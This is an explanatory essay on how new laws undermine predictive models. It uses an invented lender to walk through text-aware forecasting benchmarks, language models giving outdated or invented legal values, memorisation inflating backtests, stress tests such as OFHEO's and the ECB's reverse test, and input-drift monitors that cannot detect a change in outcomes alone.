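A date column can't distinguish a law that bans collection calls from one that limits them to office hours. A forecaster that accepts text can use the law's wording and evidence about its effect, such as a report that defaults tripled in another state after a similar ban. With the law's text alone, the forecaster has a description of the change but no evidence of how it will affect defaults. The report provides some evidence, provided that borrowers in the two states are alike.

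Researchers call this context-aided forecasting. *Context is Key* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which the text accompanying a time series is essential to a good forecast, and people assessed how relevant the text was. *Dr-CiK* (2026) builds on this kind of task and tests whether evidence found by a research agent can replace the supplied text. It compares forecasts on 225 tasks using the numbers alone, the numbers with the agent's summary, and the numbers with the original text.

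The original text substantially improved the forecasts of a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and of an agent built on it. The research agent's summaries closed only part of the gap. A third forecaster, Aurora, accepts text but produced much the same forecasts with or without it. The benchmark caps the error on any one task at 5 on its scale so that a few huge misses don't dominate the average. This makes sense for ranking forecasters, but a lender cares most about those misses.

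A forecaster can therefore accept text without using it. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasters on a large collection of time series paired with text, then checked whether they used the text by removing it or swapping it for text from another task. Some results for one forecaster, TimeLLM, improved when the text was missing or wrong. Training on the collection had still improved TimeLLM overall, so a team that looked only at its accuracy would have missed the problem.

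The lender can run the same check before the collection law takes effect. It would request one forecast with the notice of the law, one without it and one with a notice about something irrelevant, such as parking fees. It could also request a fourth with the notice reversed, so that the law permits more calls instead of banning them. If the forecast stays at 2% in all four cases, the text has no influence. If it moves in the right direction, the forecaster uses the text, though the size of the change may still be wrong.

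### Language models and outdated law

A language model's training data end at a *knowledge cutoff*, and without a search tool it has no information about later laws. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) lists the providers' stated cutoffs for Anthropic models as 31 July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31 January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Its benchmark tests models on amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on a stated date. It compares each answer with the provision's full history to distinguish outdated answers from invented ones.

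On 880 questions, Opus 5.5 gave the right value for 46.7%, an outdated value for 6.5% and some other wrong value for 46.4%. Of those 408 other wrong answers, 359 did not appear anywhere in the recorded history, so invented figures were a much bigger problem than outdated ones. In a second run with eight models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. But when a value has a long history, more answers count as outdated. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent earlier value, the difference shrank to 3.9 points and could have been due to chance, so he does not consider the effect robust.

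According to an audit of the Norwegian model Borealis 1, quoted in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), a test rewarded confident recall of legal thresholds, and the same habit produces confident errors once a threshold changes. Choosing a model by its score on such a test therefore risks selecting one that makes these errors.

The cutoff shows more clearly in questions written to depend on a recent amendment. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 115 such questions about German law. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. The paper compares answers given from memory, with web search, and with a database containing only the versions of statutes in force on the date in question. The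 table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome and the share that fully applied the right version of the law.

| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

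Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so some correct outcomes from memory were lucky guesses, and neither model gave any fully correct line of reasoning when answering from memory. The comparison slightly understates how well the models can answer from memory, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts supplied, and in that condition there were none. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better, but the date filter didn't depend on the model's judgement, and accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed it.

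Models also make the opposite error, applying new law to old events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases decided after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Courts still apply the old statutes to many events from before that year. All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law, mostly because they cited the new code for old events. Yet when asked directly which statute a provision came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time.

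Extra reasoning seldom fixed this, but short hints about which law applies often did. A weak hint raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 0.13 to 0.50 at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose less, from below 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13.

By contrast, *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that models tested on LawShift, Han and colleagues' (2025) benchmark of newly amended law, fell back on outdated legal concepts. Both findings make sense if models favour whichever version of a law dominated their training data. The Civil Code had been in force for about five years when Huang and colleagues ran their tests, but when a law is brand new, the old version still dominates the data.

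The lender could run into both errors with the collection law. Loans made before the law might stay under the old rules for years, so the right forecast for each loan depends on both the date of the loan and the date of the law.

### Searching for the change

A search tool can find a law newer than the model's training cutoff, but it also finds old pages. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), found that outdated documents can make a model get answers wrong that it would otherwise get right. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. A later act may also replace an earlier one without explicitly repealing it, for example by setting new tax brackets, and a search for the word "repealed" would miss this. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests this as one of seven relations between legal acts.

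A model may misread even the right document. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases each decision had overruled. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, named the right cases 73% and 71% of the time. When asked to confirm 236 true overrulings, GPT-5 confirmed 75% and wrongly denied 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 42% and answered "unknown" for most of the others, an error that a person can catch more easily than a wrong denial. Newer models have replaced all five.

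How much an outdated or mismatched version of the law hurts a model's answers depends on what changed. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) found in *NitiBench+* that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. They gave 13 models either the text in force at the time of the case or the current text, and graded the answers out of 10. Using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule itself, and by 0.79 points where the law was no longer on the books. It made no difference where only the wording had changed. These losses are small compared with the models' other errors, since even the best model on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 7.78 with a search tool and the law of the right date.

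These results support giving the lender's language model a narrow job. It can watch for bills and amendments and record each one's title, dates and affected provisions, with a link to the official text. Someone then checks the entry, and ordinary software uses it to set the date column. The lender estimates the size of the effect from its trial or its small causal model, where a mistake is easier to trace than in a language model's one-step forecast.

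### Why backtests flatter language models

If a team also wants a language model to forecast the effect of a rule change, testing it on past changes may overstate its accuracy, because its training text may describe what happened. The same test is fair for a scorecard fitted only to loans made before the change.

The return of student-loan delinquencies to credit files in early 2025 would be a poor test of Claude Opus 5.5's forecasting, because the results may be in its training data. The test would describe the situation as of February 2025 and ask the model to forecast how far credit scores would fall. Economists published the actual declines that May, more than a year before the model's stated cutoff. The model could therefore reproduce the published figures and give an explanation that might look like a forecast.

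Suppose a model recalls the outcome for a share r of the past changes in a backtest and has an average error e on the rest. The backtest then shows an average error of

(1 − r) × e.

If a model's true error is 4 percentage points but it recalls the outcomes of 75% of the laws in a backtest, its measured error is 1 point. Its error on the next law, which nobody has written about yet, is still 4 points. A more capable model may recall more outcomes, so its lead over a weaker model in a backtest can come partly from memory.

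Telling the model to ignore everything after February 2025 doesn't remove what it learned in training. A search tool can also reveal later information, because a page with an old date may contain later edits, and a search engine may rank pages by what turned out to matter. Models' effective training cutoffs also often differ from the reported ones, according to research by Cheng and colleagues that Nicolaysen cites.

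Removing names and dates makes recall harder, but it also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use, and a well-known series may still be recognisable from its numbers. A team can restrict the backtest to changes well after the model's training cutoff, but for a model from this summer there would be few such changes, and most of the affected loans would not yet have had time to default. The lender can build the cleanest record itself by saving a dated forecast for every relevant bill, together with the model version and the documents supplied, and scoring the forecast when the outcome is known.

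### Live questions and what they leave out

Forecasting tournaments avoid the leak in the same way, by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models this way. Models estimate the probability of an event, such as a figure exceeding some value by a given date. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that earlier research on questions of this type found that more capable models forecast better. Karger was also the lead author of the ForecastBench paper.

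Success on such yes-or-no questions is good evidence that a model can estimate whether the collection law will pass. It is weaker evidence that the model can forecast the default rate afterwards, which requires a number and a range around it. A model can score well on yes-or-no questions and still get that range very wrong.

Suppose two forecasters predict the number of new infections per day three months from now. Both give a 20% chance of more than 500. The first gives a 10% chance of more than 1,000, and the second gives a 10% chance of more than 100,000. The number turns out to be 200. Both get the same squared error for the 500 threshold, 0.2² = 0.04. The standard penalty for a 90th-percentile forecast f that lies above the outcome y is 0.1 × (f − y), which gives 80 for the first forecaster and 9,980 for the second. The difference also matters in practice, because a hospital that planned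 for 100,000 infections a day would have rented far more beds than one that planned for 1,000.

### More capable models and growth that stops

Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts of whole ranges of outcomes and found a case where more capable models do worse. They tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each model gave five percentiles per forecast. The score, called CRPS, in effect adds up the squared error at every possible threshold. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if more capable models are always more accurate and −1 if they are always less accurate.

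The researchers' main test used computer players in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow and sometimes collapse. The models read a report on the state of a game and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population. The researchers generated the games themselves, so no model could have read the outcomes. The correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance was +0.67 at the shortest of seven horizons, meaning more capable models did better, but −0.42 at the longest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45.

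Something similar happened with real and simulated series that grow faster and faster and may then break.

| Series | Forecast distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic, cut short by a health measure | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Steady linear growth with a sudden drop | 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
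| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The linear series served as a control, with the same kind of drop as the epidemic but no accelerating growth before it. More capable models did better on it, so a sudden break alone doesn't produce the reversal. One appendix describes the control's correlation as null and another gives +0.52, but neither is negative. Influenza, which overshoots less than measles, showed no reversal either.

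More capable models detected the acceleration and extended it further. Their low-percentile forecasts hardly moved, but their 90th-percentile forecasts rose with the trend and ended far above the outcome when growth stopped. In a test of Meta's Llama 3.1, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of epidemic series for the 70-billion-parameter version and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter version. It never did so on linear series.

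In most of these tests, the models received bare numbers without being told that they described an epidemic or house prices. Nobody could have known from 60 days of rising numbers that a government would intervene on day 100, so the models lacked the information they needed. Merrill and colleagues therefore also gave the models more context. A general warning that the trend might not continue made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but naming the subject helped in some cases. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though some of that gain may come from models recalling the actual course of the pandemic. For measles, one sentence identifying the numbers as data on a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks.

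Naming the country and period did not improve the hyperinflation forecasts, and a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy during each of the 12 episodes, which came from 10 countries, and the models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers. The two misses concerned Indonesia before its currency collapsed. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and the median was about seven million times too high. When a prompt includes notice of a new law, a sensible comment from the model about that law therefore doesn't prove that its forecast accounts for it.

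This evidence doesn't establish a general law about capable models. The correlation of −0.42 in the game has a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. The measles result at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 without the three Mistral models. For house prices, COVID-19 and hyperinflation, the researchers chose episodes in which a break had already happened, so those results don't show how often the problem would arise in use. The ranking of models also depends on how their forecasts are scored. At 16 weeks, measles cases were below the models' 90th percentile only 21% of the time instead of 90%, so most forecasts were too low. The higher percentiles of more capable models were closer to the correct rate, but some overshot so far that the average error was still worse.

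The tests on real series and simulated epidemics also ran most reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting, but that probably doesn't explain the result. In the game, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned normally, and three leading models improved little at long horizons when the researchers reran 300 measles series with more reasoning. It is unknown whether models released after the study, such as Claude Opus 5.5, fit the pattern.

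The lender's default rate is normally stable, so most of its forecasts don't have the shape that caused these errors, but a forecast for the half-price settlement scheme might. If the default rate started at 2.5% and grew by a quarter each month as advice spread online, extending the trend for a year would give 2.5% × 1.25¹² = 36%. In this invented example, the rate levels off at 6% because only some borrowers gain from missing payments on purpose. The lender can estimate the size of that group from its loan balances and use it as a ceiling for any model's forecast.

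## Stress testing against rules that do not yet exist

A model may forecast the effect of a new law badly even when its inputs include the law, so the model's owner also needs to know how much damage a bad forecast could do. A *stress test* calculates how a stated adverse scenario would affect a model's results or the decisions based on them. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors in the United States and Europe have relied on such tests to judge whether banks have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

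### Running a scenario through the predictor

In a standard stress test, the tester chooses a scenario, such as a recession, and translates it into values for the model's inputs. The tester then runs the model on those values and adds up the losses.

For the invented lender, a recession that doubled the number of flagged applicants would cut monthly profit from $1.57 million to $1.39 million, because the lender would make fewer loans. If half of all applicants had a flag, profit would be $0.87 million, and if all of them did, the lender would make no loans. It lends only where the predictor outputs 2%, so no combination of inputs produces a loss.

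The collection law would leave the inputs unchanged and cost the lender $0.70 million a month. The standard test misses this cost because it uses default rates fitted under the old law. To include the law, the tester has to change the default rate itself. Each extra percentage point of default costs $63 per loan, or $567,000 a month on 9,000 loans. Estimating the new rate is harder than calculating its cost, and requires a trial, another state's experience or a causal model.

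Adding inputs can hide this problem. If the predictor also used local unemployment, the tester could raise that input until the output reached 6%, matching the total loss under the collection law. But the extra defaults would come from borrowers in places with few jobs, not from those who pay only after a call, so a lender that used this test to decide which loans to stop making would turn away the wrong people.

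### The official test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An official stress test in the United States failed before 2008 because it relied on outdated relationships. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy or guarantee home loans, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in loans by mid-2008. A 1992 law created their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base their minimum capital on a stress test. When the test took effect in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that companies that met its standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

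*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business. OFHEO's model forecast defaults from inputs such as a loan's age, its size relative to the price of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Every quarter, OFHEO ran the companies' current loans through a ten-year scenario in which house prices followed the path they had taken in one southern region from 1984 to 1993.

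To separate the model's faults from the scenario's, Frame and his co-authors gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Both at the end of 2007 and in 2008, it still forecast that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual default rates were about 2.0% and 2.5%, four to five times as high, so the test would have failed even with a perfect scenario. One change was in how strongly the risk of default rose with the size of the loan relative to the house price. In data from before 2000, borrowers whose loan covered more than 90% of the house price were about four times as likely to default as those whose loan covered less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

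Refitting the same model every quarter on the latest seven years of data cut the forecast errors by about half during the housing bust. Frame and colleagues also tried adding inputs, and local unemployment and county-level house prices helped most. They then calculated when each version would have shown that the companies needed more capital for guarantees than the legal minimum of 0.45% of the loans.

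| Version of the model | Minimum too low, OFHEO's house-price scenario | Minimum too low, actual house prices as the scenario | Estimated loss in late 2008, OFHEO's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.70% |
| Refitted, with more inputs | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | 3.70% |

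The original version gave a warning in the same quarter that the government took over the companies. The dates based on actual house prices overstate what OFHEO could have achieved, since nobody in 2006 knew how prices would move. In OFHEO's scenario, prices fell by 11% from their peak, while they actually fell by almost 18%. Frame and his co-authors don't consider this alone a flaw, because making the companies hold enough capital for any conceivable fall could cost more than it was worth. But they criticise the scenario for letting prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, since loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

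The test also covered only loans that the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run at the end of 2005 could not include them. The invented lender could make the same mistake, because a stress test of its existing loans would show no effect from a collection law that applied only to new loans.

OFHEO had reasons for leaving the model unchanged. The 1992 law required a public test that anyone with the data could apply, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any change would have required another public consultation, in which OFHEO would have faced two companies with great political influence. According to Frame and colleagues, publication also weakened the companies' incentive to manage risk themselves and would have let them take risks that the model captured poorly.

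Refitting helps less when a rule changes suddenly. Mortgage lending and house prices changed over several years, so recent loans contained evidence of the new relationships. On the day the collection law took effect, the lender would have no such evidence, however often it had refitted its predictor.

### Working backwards from a loss

A *reverse stress test* starts from an unacceptable loss and works back to the events that could cause it. For the lender, the starting point might be any month in which new loans lose money on average. Its expected result for a month is

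loans × [(1 − p) × gain − p × loss],

where p is the default rate, the gain is $300 per repaid loan and the loss is $6,000 per default. A law can make this result negative only by changing p, the gain or the loss, because making fewer loans shrinks the profit without turning it into a loss. If only one of them changes, the lender breaks even when the default rate reaches 4.76%, when the gain falls to about $122, or when the loss rises to $14,700.

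Reaching 4.76% takes about 249 more defaults a month than the usual 180. The lender can now look for laws that could produce them.

| Law | What would bring the lender to break-even |
|---|---|
| Ban on collection calls | 55% of the 450 borrowers who now pay after a call stop paying |
| Half-price debt settlement | 3% of the 8,370 borrowers who now pay without a call miss payments on purpose |
| Deletion of missed-payment flags | 985 of the 1,000 flagged applicants lose their flag |

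The settlement figure assumes that each settled debt costs as much as an ordinary default. If it costs only half as much, about twice as many borrowers would have to use the scheme to have the same effect. Even so, the scheme deserves more attention than its small effect so far suggests, because it is open to many more borrowers than the ban on calls would affect.

Two laws can also together cause a loss that neither would cause alone. If a ban on calls led a third of the 450 to stop paying, defaults would rise to 3.67%. If 1.5% of the 8,370 used the settlement scheme, defaults would rise to 3.4%. Under both laws, defaults would reach about 5.07%, so a lender that tested one law at a time would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

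Some laws change the break-even rate itself. If a lower cap on interest rates cut the gain on a repaid loan to $150, the lender would break even at a default rate of 2.44%, and about 40 extra defaults a month would bring it to that rate. The test should therefore start from the loss of money, not from a fixed default rate.

### The European Central Bank's exercise

In December 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, announced a reverse stress test of 110 of them on geopolitical risk (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test*, 2025). Geopolitical risk includes wars and cyberattacks, but also rule changes such as economic sanctions.

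In its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the ECB set every bank the same minimum loss, a fall of 3 percentage points in its core capital ratio. This ratio, formally the Common Equity Tier 1 ratio, is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need a scenario that destroyed about €3 billion of capital, if those assets stayed the same. In past crisis years, the median fall among EU countries' banking sectors that lost capital was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so the ECB considered 3 points conservative but not extreme. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss.

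Each bank then designed a geopolitical scenario that would cause the loss and calculated the effects with its own models. It also had to list what it would do in response. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would offer new support. Otherwise, a bank could have appeared safe just by assuming a helpful rule change.

The ECB (2026) announced the results on 31 July and concluded that banks could generally produce economically meaningful scenarios. Loan losses and lower income accounted for most of the fall in capital. But banks differed greatly in how extreme a shock they needed to reach the same loss, and some needed shocks beyond what the historical record makes plausible. According to the ECB, such a bank may have little risk, or its models may respond too weakly to the scenario. The invented lender's predictor is an extreme example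 of a weak response, because no input reaches the threshold. A reverse test can expose this weakness before a law does, if the tester treats an implausible scenario as a possible fault in the model rather than proof of safety.

Other results pointed to faults in the models. Some banks' models projected lower loan losses when the economy got worse. Several banks projected little strain on their cash and other liquid assets despite losing so much capital, although the two problems usually occur together in a crisis.

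Banks were sometimes too optimistic about their own responses as well. To limit the damage, 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends, 50% to reduce or stop new business, and 40% to sell loans or other assets. These plans look reasonable for one bank, but buyers would pay less if many banks sold at once. A new law creates the same problem because it applies to every lender on the same day. If the invented lender planned to sell its loans once the collection law passed, its competitors would probably try to sell theirs too.

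The exercise is good evidence that reverse tests reveal weak models and unrealistic plans, but it doesn't show whether the banks' loss estimates were accurate, because checking them would require the scenarios to happen. The ECB will not use the results to adjust its guidance on how much extra capital banks should hold, though serious weaknesses in a bank's risk management could affect its binding capital requirement.

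### Writing scenarios from public documents

To find laws to test against, the lender can return to its audit of the training window and look for proposals to change each rule that did not change during that period.

- A bill contains the proposed wording and often a start date. Legislators may amend both, so the lender should write a narrow version and a broad one.
- A consultation paper describes a rule that an agency is considering, sometimes with an estimate of its costs. The lender should check whether that estimate allows for people changing their behaviour.
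- A court docket, the list of a court's filings and hearings, shows which existing rules or contract terms are under challenge. A ruling may take effect without a transition period and apply to old loans, so each possible outcome needs its own scenario.
- A law already in force abroad can supply a measured effect, and it may suggest a change that nobody has yet proposed at home. Courts, wages and bankruptcy rules differ between countries, so the foreign figure should inform a range and not serve as the forecast.

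For each scenario, the lender writes down who the law covers, when it starts and whether it applies to existing loans. It then works out whether the law would change the default rate, the gain or the loss, and gives a low and a high value for the change. If no one has measured the effect, simple counts can still limit the estimate. For example, a ban on calls can't push defaults above the 630 borrowers who fall behind each month unless people who now pay on time also react. The lender has to pick a number for that reaction and label it as an assumption. In the table, it assumes that up to 1% of the 8,370 borrowers who now pay on time would stop paying.

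| Scenario | Source | Assumed range | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only in office hours | Narrow version of a bill | 0 to 112 extra defaults | $1.57 million to $0.86 million gain |
| Ban on all calls | Broad version of the same bill | 225 to 534 extra defaults | $0.15 million gain to $1.80 million loss |
| A loan fee becomes illegal | Court case | Gain per repaid loan falls to $250 or $200 | $1.13 million or $0.68 million gain |
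| Flags deleted from credit files | Law abroad | 500 to 1,000 flags deleted | $0.77 million gain to $0.02 million loss |

The lender should keep both ends of each range, because a midpoint would not show whether it could lose money. The lender stays profitable throughout the range for office-hours calls, so more research on that version of the rule would change little. The range for a full ban runs from a small gain to a large loss, so a trial of the calls is worth paying for. The lender should also combine scenarios that could occur together, such as the ban and the loss of the fee.

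These ranges are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. A team that wants to keep lending can choose a high value just below break-even, so someone outside that team should set the limits before anyone computes the results. The lender must also update the scenarios when a bill changes, or it will repeat OFHEO's mistake.

### Laws that nobody thought of

The obvious objection to scenarios is that they include only what their designers imagined. In *Crisis?*, Pielichata (2026) criticised the ECB's exercise for failing to anticipate the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict and the closure of the strait, but some may have added it after the trouble there began, so that share is weak evidence of foresight. The ECB notes that it had asked each bank for the scenario most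 relevant to its own business, not the most likely one.

Reverse tests partly answer this objection because the threshold doesn't depend on the event. A lender that has planned for 249 extra defaults a month can use the plan whatever law causes them. Similarly, a bank that had worked out how an energy shortage would affect its borrowers could have used the result even if it had never named the strait. Having several people write scenarios separately also helps. The ECB's 110 banks produced a wide variety of scenarios, and a lender could ask its lawyers, debt collectors and an outside debt adviser, who would each know of different ways for borrowers to stop paying.

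A reverse test can still miss losses outside its formula. If a court ordered the lender to refund five years of interest, the default rate, the gain and the loss on new loans could all stay the same while the lender went bankrupt. The tester can add past loans, fines and legal costs to the formula, but only after thinking of them. A qualitative shock may also change several quantities at once in a combination no one has considered.

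Reverse tests also do not show how likely the loss is. Grünbichler (2026) argues in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price* that only a market could show how much insurance against a geopolitical loss should cost, and that no such market exists. The same is probably true of losses from most laws that would hurt a particular lender. Without a price or a probability, a lender cannot tell from a list of dangerous laws how much to spend on protection.

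The lender can still calculate how likely a law would have to be to justify the cost of a precaution. Suppose it could spend $240,000 a year to keep a second set of lending criteria tested and ready, and would otherwise need three months to react to the collection law. At $0.70 million a month, that delay would cost about $2.1 million, so the precaution is worthwhile if the law has more than about an 11% chance of passing in a given year. The lender only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 11%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

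## Detecting a change after deployment

Scenarios help only with laws someone thought of, so the owner of a deployed predictive model also needs a way to detect changes nobody planned for. Some monitors check only the model's inputs, which are available immediately. Others compare forecasts with outcomes, which may take a year or more to arrive.

### What an input monitor computes

*Out-of-distribution detection* identifies inputs unlike those in the training data. A detector scores each input and marks it as unusual if the score crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the common kinds of score.

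A confidence score uses the predictor's own output. The usual choice is the probability of the likeliest outcome,

s(x) = the largest P(y = c | x) over all outcomes c,

and a low value counts as unusual. For the invented lender, the score is 98% for an unflagged applicant and 70% for a flagged one.

A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance starts from the features e(x), which are the numbers a neural network computes just before its final output. It compares them with the average features μ_c of each class:

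d(x) = the smallest (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) over all classes c.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot.

A density estimate models P(X), and inputs with a low estimated probability count as unusual. The lender's two kinds of applicant have probabilities of 90% and 10%.

All these scores judge one input at a time, which is a weakness after the reporting law. Each of the 800 cleared files looks like the most ordinary file in the training data, and only the share of flagged files reveals that something happened. A monitor of whole batches is better suited to this. Many lenders use the population stability index,

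PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of group i in the reference data and qᵢ its share in the new data. A common rule of thumb, quoted by Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift. The table applies it to the lender. In both recessions, the default rates of flagged and unflagged applicants stay the same.

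| Change | Flagged applicants | PSI | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | $1.57 million gain |
| Recession | 20% | 0.08 | $1.39 million gain |
| Severe recession | 50% | 0.88 | $0.87 million gain |
| Reporting law | 2% | 0.14 | $0.29 million gain |
| Collection law | 10% | 0 | $0.70 million loss |

The index exceeds 0.2 only in the severe recession, when the predictor is still as accurate as before for each kind of applicant. It stays below 0.2 after the reporting law, which costs the lender four-fifths of its profit.

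A significance test would easily detect the reporting law's effect, because the lender would see 200 flags instead of the expected 1,000, a gap of about 27 standard deviations. But fewer flags look like good news, and so does the rise in the average confidence score from 95.2% to 97.4%, even though the default rate on the lender's loans more than doubles.

Significance tests also detect changes that don't matter. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues (2022) on deployed supply-chain models, in which every test result was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

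### Two worlds with the same inputs

The collection law has a PSI of exactly zero, and no better formula would change that. Imagine two worlds, one with the old law and one with the new. They share P(X) but differ in P(Y|X). A detector that uses only inputs is a rule that turns a batch x₁, …, xₙ into an alarm or no alarm. The chance of an alarm is the total probability of all the batches that trigger it. That probability depends on P(X) and not on Y, so

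P(alarm under the new law) = P(alarm under the old law).

When a new law leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, a detector that monitors the inputs is as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it. If it gives a false alarm in 1% of months under the old law, it has a 1% chance of an alarm in the month the new law takes effect. Lowering the threshold raises both chances equally. This holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, and also for detectors that monitor the predictor's outputs, because the predictor computes those from the inputs.

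Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. He changed the outcomes but not the inputs, then recalculated four monitors, which tracked the predictor's scores, the input features, and two measures of its certainty. None of them changed in any period. This was guaranteed because no monitor used the outcomes, and the preprint presents the result as a check on the method's structure. When he also changed the inputs, the population stability index (PSI) of the features rose by up to 1.84. Real lending drifted so much over the 11 years of data that his combined alarm score reached its maximum in later periods even without artificial changes.

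Input monitors can sometimes detect a relationship shift indirectly. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a detector without outcomes can find such a shift only if P(X) changes too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that these detectors rely on the assumption that P(X) and the relationship often change together. Both might change after the collection law if people who expect trouble repaying hear about it and apply in larger numbers. But the lender would then be measuring a side effect, and a small rise in applications could accompany a large rise in defaults.

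A monitor that reduces each input to a score can miss even a complete change of inputs. Conformal test martingales, one family of such monitors, rank each new case's score among the earlier ones and accumulate evidence of a change when the ranks stop being evenly spread. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves that none of them can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of its scores unchanged. When he replaced images of handwritten digits with images of handwritten letters, resampled to match the digits' scores, the monitor did not detect the change. Similarly, if all the lender's applicants began to come from a different region but 10% still had a flag, a monitor of the predictor's output would register no change.

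### When detection is possible

Other researchers have studied the easier task of detecting cases from classes absent from the training data, such as a dog shown to a model that sorts cats from trucks. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an algorithm trained only on ordinary cases can learn to detect all kinds of novel ones. The paper defines detection as learnable if the algorithm's expected loss approaches the best achievable loss as the training data grow.

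They prove that this is impossible in general when ordinary and novel inputs can look alike. Suppose an input is equally common among both, and a share α of future cases are novel. Treating the input as ordinary is wrong with probability α, and treating it as novel is wrong with probability 1 − α, so the best choice depends on whether α is above one half. Because the training data contain no novel cases, they provide no information about α, and any rule fixed in advance will be the wrong choice for some values of α.

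After the collection law, the old and new inputs overlap completely. The two-worlds argument covers this law directly, but the theorem, strictly speaking, doesn't, because borrowers still either repay or default and no new class appears.

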